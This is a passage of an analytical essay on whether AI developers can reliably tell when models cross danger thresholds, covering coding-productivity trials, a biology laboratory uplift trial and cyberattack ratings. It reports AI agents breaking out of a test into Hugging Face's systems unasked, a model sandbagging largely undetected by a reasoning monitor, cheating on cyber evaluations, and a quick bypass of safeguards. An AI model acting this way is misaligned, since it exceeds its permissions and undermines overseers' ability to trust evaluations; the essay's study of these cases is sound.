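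An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 60% on three tasks in ten and by 5% on the rest. The true average saving is 21.5%. If programmers keep two of every three tasks in the first group out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only about 12%.

METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. METR thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial measured, but that the data are only very weak evidence of its size.

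METR is now considering other study designs. More people might agree to work without AI if the experiments were short, intensive and better paid. Giving everyone the same tasks would prevent participants from holding some back, but the tasks would be less realistic. Assigning each person to use AI for all tasks or none would also prevent this, but it would put off even more volunteers and require a larger sample to detect the same effect. METR is also using questionnaires and records of real use.

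The available measures differ enormously:

| Method | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | 16 programmers | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| METR's trial, from August 2025 | 57 programmers | 18% less time for earlier participants, 4% less for new ones |
| Analysis of transcripts, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast |
| Survey, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Median of 1.4 to 2 times as much value, by their own account |
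| Data from GitHub, a site for sharing code | Over 100,000 programmers | 741% more lines of code, 65% more submitted changes, 20% more releases |

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats its figures as a soft upper bound on the real benefit, because people choose to use AI where it saves the most time. In the survey, METR (2026) asked about value instead of speed, since AI can lead people to do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. On its *Featured Research* page, METR gives the median and says there are reasons to doubt its size. The GitHub figures come from a study by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School, and are for agents that write code alongside a programmer. Kim reports in *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* that the researchers blamed "human bottlenecks", such as reviewing and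 testing, for the small rise in releases.

These methods cover different people and dates, and they don't all measure the same thing, so we shouldn't expect identical results. But if someone set a threshold at "doubles a programmer's productivity", whether AI had met it would depend on the method, and a company could honestly report either 741% or 20% from the same study.

The other weakness is delay. METR's second trial began in August 2025, and METR published the results six months later. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they triple in that time. METR's expenditure-horizon study compared the cost of progress by people and by AI. By the time The Decoder covered it, developers had released Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which the study did not include. METR would like an experiment that compares the same researchers with and without AI, but this is hard to organise.

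A laboratory trial with novices, the nearest equivalent in biology, takes even longer. Uplift studies therefore usually can't assess the newest model in time for its release, but they can show whether last year's tests and thresholds were any good, which helps in judging the two readings.

### Comparing verdicts with later events

Developers' verdicts are also predictions, so people can check them against later events. If the "not yet reached" reading is right, harm of the kind a threshold describes should stay rare until a model crosses it. If the verdicts have no clear relation to later harm, the "no reliable threshold" reading gains support. Later observations have helped explain instrument readings before. Gmelin's reading from Siberia became easier to explain after Joseph Adam Braun saw mercury freeze in St Petersburg in the winter of 1759–60.

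For rare disasters, this check is very slow. Suppose serious attempts to cause one happen once every two years on average, and a dangerous model would double that rate. The chance of a year with no attempts is 61% without the dangerous model and 37% with it. If we initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous, a year with no attempts would lower that only to 13%.

A year without attacks doesn't show that the model lacked the ability, because good filters may have prevented them. After an attack, investigators may not be able to tell whether the attackers used AI or whether they needed it. Computer break-ins are frequent enough to provide evidence much sooner than biological attacks would, but in either case the evidence arrives after the harm that the threshold was supposed to prevent.

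### Expert forecasts

When tests are inconclusive, people often ask experts what they expect. The programming trial is an unusually clear example of how this can go wrong. Becker and colleagues described the trial's design to specialists in economics and machine learning and asked them to predict the result. The economists expected tasks to take 39% less time with AI, and the machine-learning specialists expected 38% less. Although the two groups almost agreed, both were wrong by nearly 60 percentage points.

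Forecasters can also underestimate AI progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was about 1.9. We therefore can't correct experts' forecasts simply by assuming they always overrate AI.

Forecasts do well on one of the five checks, because a forecaster can state a precise question, a probability and a date before anything happens. They are weaker on the others. A good record on elections or benchmark scores is a kind of positive control, but it doesn't show that someone can predict a type of attack that has never happened. Agreement among forecasters may only mean that they have read the same reports. And if forecasters rely on the test results, their forecasts aren't a very different measure from the tests.

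They are probably most useful before a study begins. If both sides write down what they expect it to find and what they would conclude from each result, neither can easily claim afterwards to have expected the result all along.

### Outside assessors

An outside assessor can apply all of these checks to evidence that a company won't publish. The reliability of its verdict depends on what the assessor can see and who controls the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The paper rates the best current practice at the lowest level and the top two levels as not yet feasible. Several of its many authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, but this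 gives them no obvious reason to rate current audits so poorly.

A developer could run a positive control on assessors by training one of two otherwise identical models in a harmless but obscure skill and checking whether the assessors can find out which. An assessor that misses the planted skill is unlikely to find a dangerous one. The result would probably depend on how much access the assessor has to the models. Charnock and colleagues expect more access and time to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, because assessors can repeat surprising tests and learn more about the model.

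To set a threshold in advance, assessors need some control over what it is. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking only the company's. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Developers can now substantially influence what an assessor examines, when, and what it publishes. A verdict can also go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it, so the verdict should state exactly which version it covers.

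Confidentiality makes agreement between assessors hard to check. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for its review from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but a second team would need the same access to check METR's judgement.

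## Biological weapons: tests passed without a verdict

Biology tests started to saturate early. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, came out in July 2024. By September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about correcting faulty instructions for experiments. Human experts with internet access scored about 79%. Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each put stricter safeguards on a new model without showing that it needed them.

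### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter safeguards. These include filters that scan requests and answers to block help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. The company's policy required such safeguards if a model had reached the threshold for known weapons, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

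Anthropic activated the safeguards for Opus 4 without having determined whether the model had reached the threshold, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold not to need them, and had determined that Opus 4 didn't need the next, stricter set. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still evaluating the model and said it might remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary.

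OpenAI made a similar decision in July. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do so, but its earlier models had been close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that each recent gain might look minor, but enough of them could carry a model across the threshold. This makes the heap paradox a reason for caution, because if no single gain will ever look decisive, a company that waits for a decisive one will wait too long. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5 in August.

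The test results explain why OpenAI hesitated. ChatGPT agent did better than experts on some tests and worse on others:

| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on solving problems in virology experiments | Average of 40% | Above, like every other model in the comparison |
| 108 written-answer questions on correcting laboratory instructions | Median of 42% among 19 PhD scientists; 54% for their consensus | Below both, though the best of the models |
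| Questions on know-how that usually comes from experience | 63% for a PhD expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |

Leaked answers could also change how a model compares with scientists. OpenAI had earlier reported that its o3 model scored 43% on the laboratory instructions, just above the median scientist. After further work to exclude leaked answers, o3 scored below the median.

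OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous requests. The experts thought it could greatly help graduate students and others who already had laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgment, partly because some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

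### From a quiz score to a weapon

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, a workable plan, hands-on skill, the right materials, and the ability to produce and release the result. Experts whom Anthropic consulted said the process is prone to failure and often has one or more bottlenecks. The proxy tests cover the early requirements much better than the later ones.

| Link | How testers examine it | What remains untested |
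|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Question sets | Whether a novice can use the answers |
| Planning | Written plans that experts score, and design tasks on a computer | Whether the plan works |
| Hands-on skill | Questions about failed experiments, and a few laboratory trials | Most of the skills in a real attempt |
| Materials | Simulated attempts to obtain them | Real suppliers and their checks |
| Production and release | Written questions | Nearly everything, because nobody can safely run a full test |

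How much a better model helps depends on whether it improves the step most likely to fail. Suppose an amateur has a 90% chance of making a sound plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, so the chance of doing both is 4.5%. A model that makes the plan perfect raises this only to 5%. A model that doubles the chance of carrying it out raises it to 9%, even if it doesn't improve the plan.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) goes further than quizzes by giving models multi-step tasks that require both biology and software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts on them. In a real laboratory, one of OpenAI's smaller models also wrote and ran the instructions for a robot that successfully assembled DNA. Someone with such a robot would need less manual skill for that step, so the need for manual skill, which seems to be the most reassuring barrier for novices, may matter less in a well-equipped laboratory.

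### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested hands-on skill directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

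The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three central tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was nowhere near statistically significant.

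The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished the central tasks, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

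### What the trial can exclude

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift on the main outcome, calculated from the actual counts, runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. The trial is good evidence against the predicted 15-point uplift, at least for these people, tasks and models.

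The trial excludes much less in relative terms. The interval for the main outcome is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect. Someone who initially thought doubled odds and no effect were equally likely, and who learned only that the result wasn't significant, should therefore lower their probability of doubled odds from 50% to about 40%. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

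Whether the relative or absolute figure matters more depends on who might misuse the model. Few ordinary novices finished the tasks, so most would still fail if their success rate doubled. But if many people try, or if a few persistent ones already have a fair chance, doubling the success rate could cause a lot of harm.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they couldn't work on the tasks outside the sessions, and they had only four hours of training in using AI. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

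### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and can't easily get from text. If so, better answers from a chatbot might never help novices much. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, which counts against the strongest version of this explanation, because the researchers had expected the task to be hard for this reason. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

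In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another explanation in the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. One task included choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group asked for the right materials but only 12 of them completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

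The models had often given bad advice on this choice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They also found that the 2025 models did worse on badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory. Even so, part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a lack of good advice, which a better model can correct.

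### Evidence on newer models

Since then, most tests with people have not included laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. This is much larger than the estimate of 1.4 for laboratory tasks. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but accuracy on computer tasks and success in a laboratory are different measures, so the two figures don't show how much models improved.

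In November 2026, the developer Reflection described a small trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Novices used either its Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3, to plan how to make a dangerous virus, and graders looked for 14 elements a successful plan should contain. Nobody carried out the plans. Reflection wrote that because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, it could conclude only that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices.

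That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The small sample and outlier make the effect uncertain, and a comparison between two AI models can't show how either compares with having no AI. Reflection says it is also running laboratory trials for more capable models, but that these are at an early stage.

### The zone of ambiguity

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026. Six days later, Anthropic placed biology in its "zone of ambiguity", where passes on quick tests no longer provided a strong argument either way. It also said that an extensive laboratory trial it had supported hadn't resolved the question.

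It didn't name the trial, but its description fits this one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, provided funding for it. The trial included Opus 4, whose status Anthropic had been unable to settle in May 2025, so it came close to answering the original question nine months later.

The result still didn't settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic hadn't put a number on "significantly", so it was unclear whether making a task 1.4 times as likely to succeed would count. The pooled estimate suggests that the models would fall below a threshold set at tripling the chance of success, and probably above one set at raising it by a quarter. For a threshold set at doubling, the interval includes values on both sides. A larger trial would have narrowed the interval, but someone would still have had to choose the threshold.

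### One threshold reached and another not

Anthropic reached a firmer view on known weapons later in 2026. *Section 2*, a set of notes on its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the threshold as likely crossed because the model can give "specific, actionable information" that may save even experts time.

This is indirect evidence about novices, because an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which the people in the laboratory trial often couldn't do. A company can still reasonably apply its safeguards on this basis, since waiting for proof that beginners can succeed would mean waiting for something close to an attack. But the verdict depends on judging how useful the information would be, and a stricter assessor could conclude from the same answers that the question is still open.

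For novel weapons, Anthropic has continued to report that its models are below the threshold for replacing scarce specialists. Anthropic called the May 2026 rewording of that threshold a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

The November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied partly on an exercise in which teams of experts worked on research problems with the model. Zvi quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report, with this model or any earlier one, had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was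 only superficially relevant.

The low feasibility scores are stronger evidence for the verdict than the time savings are against it. A model can't replace a leading specialist if its ideas wouldn't work, even if it produces them faster. However, some of the failures came from the software around the model. Teams reported serious problems with it, which another user might fix.

Zvi agreed that the model was below the threshold, but asked what higher score would have put it above. Without a stated cutoff, a feasibility score of 5 could lead to either verdict. Zvi also doubted that the method would detect when a model crosses the threshold.

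MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the same verdict for Mythos 5.1 and pointed out that the verdict depended heavily on tests that people have to run. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for this threshold in May. Exercises with experts are harder to saturate than quizzes, but they are slow, and the results vary with the experts who take part.

Anthropic's safeguards don't depend entirely on these verdicts. Anthropic releases its most capable model in two versions. Fable, for general use, has extra restrictions on biology, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and pass them to the less capable Opus 5. These restrictions limit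 the harm from a mistaken verdict as long as the filters work and nobody steals the weights, but they also restrict a good deal of legitimate research.

### What the five checks find

The quick tests do badly on known cases. Every model OpenAI compared on the virology questions scored above the human average, including the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not classed as High. If GPT-4o was below that threshold, as OpenAI assumed, passing this test doesn't distinguish models above the threshold from those below it.

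The laboratory trial had no group with advice known to be good. A third group could have messaged a human virologist instead of an AI. If that group had done much better than the others, the AI's advice would have been at fault. If it had failed as often, the obstacle would have been manual skill.

The trial's test was much better specified in advance, because the researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly stated what result would show that a threshold had or had not been reached, so each could decide afterwards what 5.2% against 6.6% meant.

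Independent reviewers agree more than the phrase "zone of ambiguity" might suggest. Zvi shares Anthropic's view that the threshold for novel weapons has not yet been reached. The disagreement about the laboratory trial is mainly about why AI helped so little, and therefore how far the result applies to later models. It does not change the original count of who finished the tasks.

Different tests give very different impressions of the risk. Models beat most experts on some quizzes and greatly improve novices' accuracy on computer tasks, but they made little measurable difference to who finished the work in a laboratory. These results are compatible because the tests cover different steps in making a weapon, but a developer could choose a test to support either a high or a low estimate of the risk.

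Later events have added little evidence so far. In September 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported the company's statement that it had stopped people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. This suggests that there are attempts at misuse for the filters to block, but it doesn't show whether those people would have succeeded with the model's help.

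### Further off, or impossible to locate in time

The laboratory trial is the best evidence that models have not yet reached the thresholds in biology. Judging by the mid-2025 models' quiz scores, novices should have gained a lot from using them, and forecasters expected them to, but they gained much less. Experts using current models also got low feasibility scores for novel weapons, which supports the same conclusion. In both cases, people working with a model achieved much less than its knowledge alone might suggest.

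For known weapons, this argument is now much weaker. It applies to models that were already old when the results came out, and newer models no longer make some of the same mistakes. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview probably crossed the threshold, the gap the trial found in 2025 closed within about a year, and no published laboratory trial recorded the change.

The "no reliable threshold" reading explains the delay better. Anthropic had to choose its safeguards for Opus 4 in May 2025, but the results of the trial that could have informed the choice came out in February 2026 and didn't settle the question. Nobody located the threshold in time for the release, though this doesn't prove that it can't be located, since more participants and a number in place of "significantly" would have helped.

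Repeating the same tasks with each new generation of models would at least show whether the uplift is growing. Researchers could prepare the laboratory, scoring and recruitment in advance and start as soon as a model is ready. Even then, eight weeks of laboratory work would be a long wait for a company about to release its next model, so the company would have to apply the stricter safeguards before the results came in.

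## Cyberattack: a threshold declared crossed

Testers can assess hacking much faster than they can assess laboratory work. They can let a model attack an isolated copy of a real system, where it harms nobody, and often know within hours whether it has broken in. If developers can show that a model has crossed any danger threshold, we expect they can show it for hacking.

OpenAI treated one model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and declared another Critical in September. Roughly, a High model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, and a Critical one can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. So developers do sometimes declare a threshold crossed, but it is less clear that another assessor would have reached the same verdict.

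### High as a precaution

OpenAI's models had improved quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small system to retrieve hidden text. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the models' success rate rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In the report on its November model, OpenAI said it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

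GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past cyberattacks that did severe harm had all required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating a whole attack and operating consistently. OpenAI had a test for each skill, but considered passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the exercises followed scripted paths, one test covered only web applications, and the practice networks had no defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High.

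The model may not have been much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent to rate High. The new model succeeded 90% of the time on the consistency test, and the old one 87%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag exercises. The difference between them may have been clearer on the practice networks.

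Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, while Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the model the first that "hits 'high'". Anyone who read only Altman's post would have thought OpenAI had confirmed that the model reached this level, when it had applied the rating as a precaution.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

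On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical. It based this on a few days of preliminary tests and on expert assessments. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold.

The September documents contain much more direct evidence. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than some of its other results, because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. On the newer set of 20 flaws, Astra scored 31.5% according to the card and 39.0% according to the launch announcement. Both scores are far above the 5.5% achieved by GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same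 family. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test.

The most important evidence came from trials on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but they weren't allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

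In February, OpenAI reasoned from proxy tests that it couldn't rule out High. By September, it had seen the model do something close to what the Critical threshold describes. Although a model can hide an ability, it can't easily fake a break-in that experts have checked, so a success like this is also hard to dismiss.

One concern is that Astra could hide an ability during testing. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without being detected, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it holds back on its own. But because hiding an ability would lower a test score, the verdict that Astra has crossed the cyber threshold is more reliable than the same document's verdict that it is below High in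 AI self-improvement.

### The restrictions that followed

In August OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. When it released Astra in September, it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, to follow. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of a flaw, and the version for vetted defenders completed 92%. Public protection therefore depends on the filters and on how well OpenAI vets applicants.

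The safeguards may also hinder ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. The company might have introduced many of them after the break-in even without a Critical level.

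### A simulated attack without defenders

AISI has tested several models on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish, in April 2026. A second network, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

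| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Complete attacks on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 steps on average | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in a later post | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that complete the task. For three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%; for six, it is about 26% to 88%. But one success is enough to show that a model can do the task.

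The failures were less informative. When Mythos Preview first failed on Cooling Tower, AISI warned that this didn't show that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A newer version of the same model completed the attack within weeks, so the first result was not an upper limit.

The networks are also easier than many real ones. The model starts with access to the network, no one defends the network, and the usual defensive software is missing. There is also no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, so even ten successes out of ten on these networks wouldn't establish that a model had reached it.

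### The revised doubling time

AISI also measures time horizons on shorter hacking exercises. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's November 2025 estimate that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and by May AISI couldn't say whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

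The revision raises the expected yearly growth in horizons from 2.8-fold, at eight months per doubling, to 5.9-fold, at 4.7 months. A developer that set a yearly safety margin by the first estimate would have made it less than half as large as the second estimate required, and the next two models showed that even the larger margin might be too small.

AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on any single model, and leaving out any one model gave values between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A bigger problem was that only six of its test tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not put a useful upper limit on its time horizon.

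This happened even though AISI ran the models with simple software and limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a horizon. A fixed limit is sensible for comparing models over time, but models can do more with larger budgets, so the resulting trend is a poor basis for ruling out a capability.

### Who called the tests exhausted

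The strongest claims that public cyber benchmarks are exhausted came from Armadin, a company that sells continuous attack testing by AI. Because this is an alternative to public benchmarks, Armadin has an interest in calling them useless. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted Armadin's co-founder, David Slater. He said that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 it considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin had used extra training and human expertise, so its result does not describe models as their developers released them.

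Evaluators made narrower statements. In April, AISI had written that practice networks without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a harder benchmark in June. The company also earns money from testing, but its benchmark can at least show whether models still fail.

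OpenAI's record partly supports Slater. In February, OpenAI based the High rating on capture-the-flag exercises and a consistency test. By September it had retired both because models had saturated them. SRE-Bench, a public benchmark it had just adopted, was also nearly saturated, with Astra solving 99.2% of the challenges when given four attempts at each.

But another public benchmark, ExploitGym, was still hard in July. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest released model, scored no higher than 30.3% on it. Slater's description fits the tests that existed in late 2025 much better than those that followed. Test builders found harder tasks within months, but they may soon need harder ones again because models are improving so fast.

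High scores may also be misleading. In a July blog post, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Real break-ins and earlier ratings

AISI tested models on undefended networks, so its results did not show whether models could break into real companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had done so during cybersecurity tests, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*.

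The Hugging Face case is the most useful one for checking a rating. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part and that a second, unreleased model played a key role. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and the break-in suggests that this rating was at least not too cautious. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week later.

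The rating may even have been too low. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Whether the break-in qualifies depends on how well protected Hugging Face was and how much of the work the unreleased model did. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. That is relevant to the risk from users, but the rating is supposed to describe what the model can do without safeguards.

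OpenAI's later ratings depend partly on its rating of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol below Critical after finding that it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, so if the older model was underrated, the newer one probably is too. Even so, both are clearly weaker than Astra. In an internal test of breaking through software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, while the other two models succeeded on one each.

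### Similar models under different rules

Each developer defines its own levels, so OpenAI's High has no exact equivalent at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but AISI's tests allow a rough comparison of two models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks.

The public's access to models of roughly similar measured ability depended heavily on which company had built them. The Decoder points out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and to software developers, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group. The newer version of Mythos Preview later did better than GPT-5.5 on the practice networks, so Anthropic may have had more reason for caution than it appeared from the first scores. But AISI had needed only six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's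 safeguards that worked on every malicious request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

### Would another assessor agree?

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is the nearest thing to a second opinion on the model. It reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, and Irregular judged that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But it had no success against "fully hardened targets" and solved no challenges in Elite, the hardest category.

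This doesn't refute OpenAI. There were only seven Elite challenges, and failing all seven is compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%, by the calculation used earlier for 50 failures. Irregular had also misjudged how hard some challenges would be, since Astra solved 39% of the Hard ones but only 30% of the Medium ones. OpenAI let Astra run for more than a day with up to 64 helper agents, which may have brought out abilities that other tests missed.

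The disagreement may also be about what the threshold's words mean. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's public evidence covers successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. Two products aren't many, although a very large number of systems may run them. The threshold also doesn't define "hardened". Irregular's browser attack worked with one of the main protections switched off, while OpenAI's worked on the official release. Given this evidence, one assessor could call Astra Critical and another could call it High with alarming exceptions, and neither would be wrong about what the model can do.

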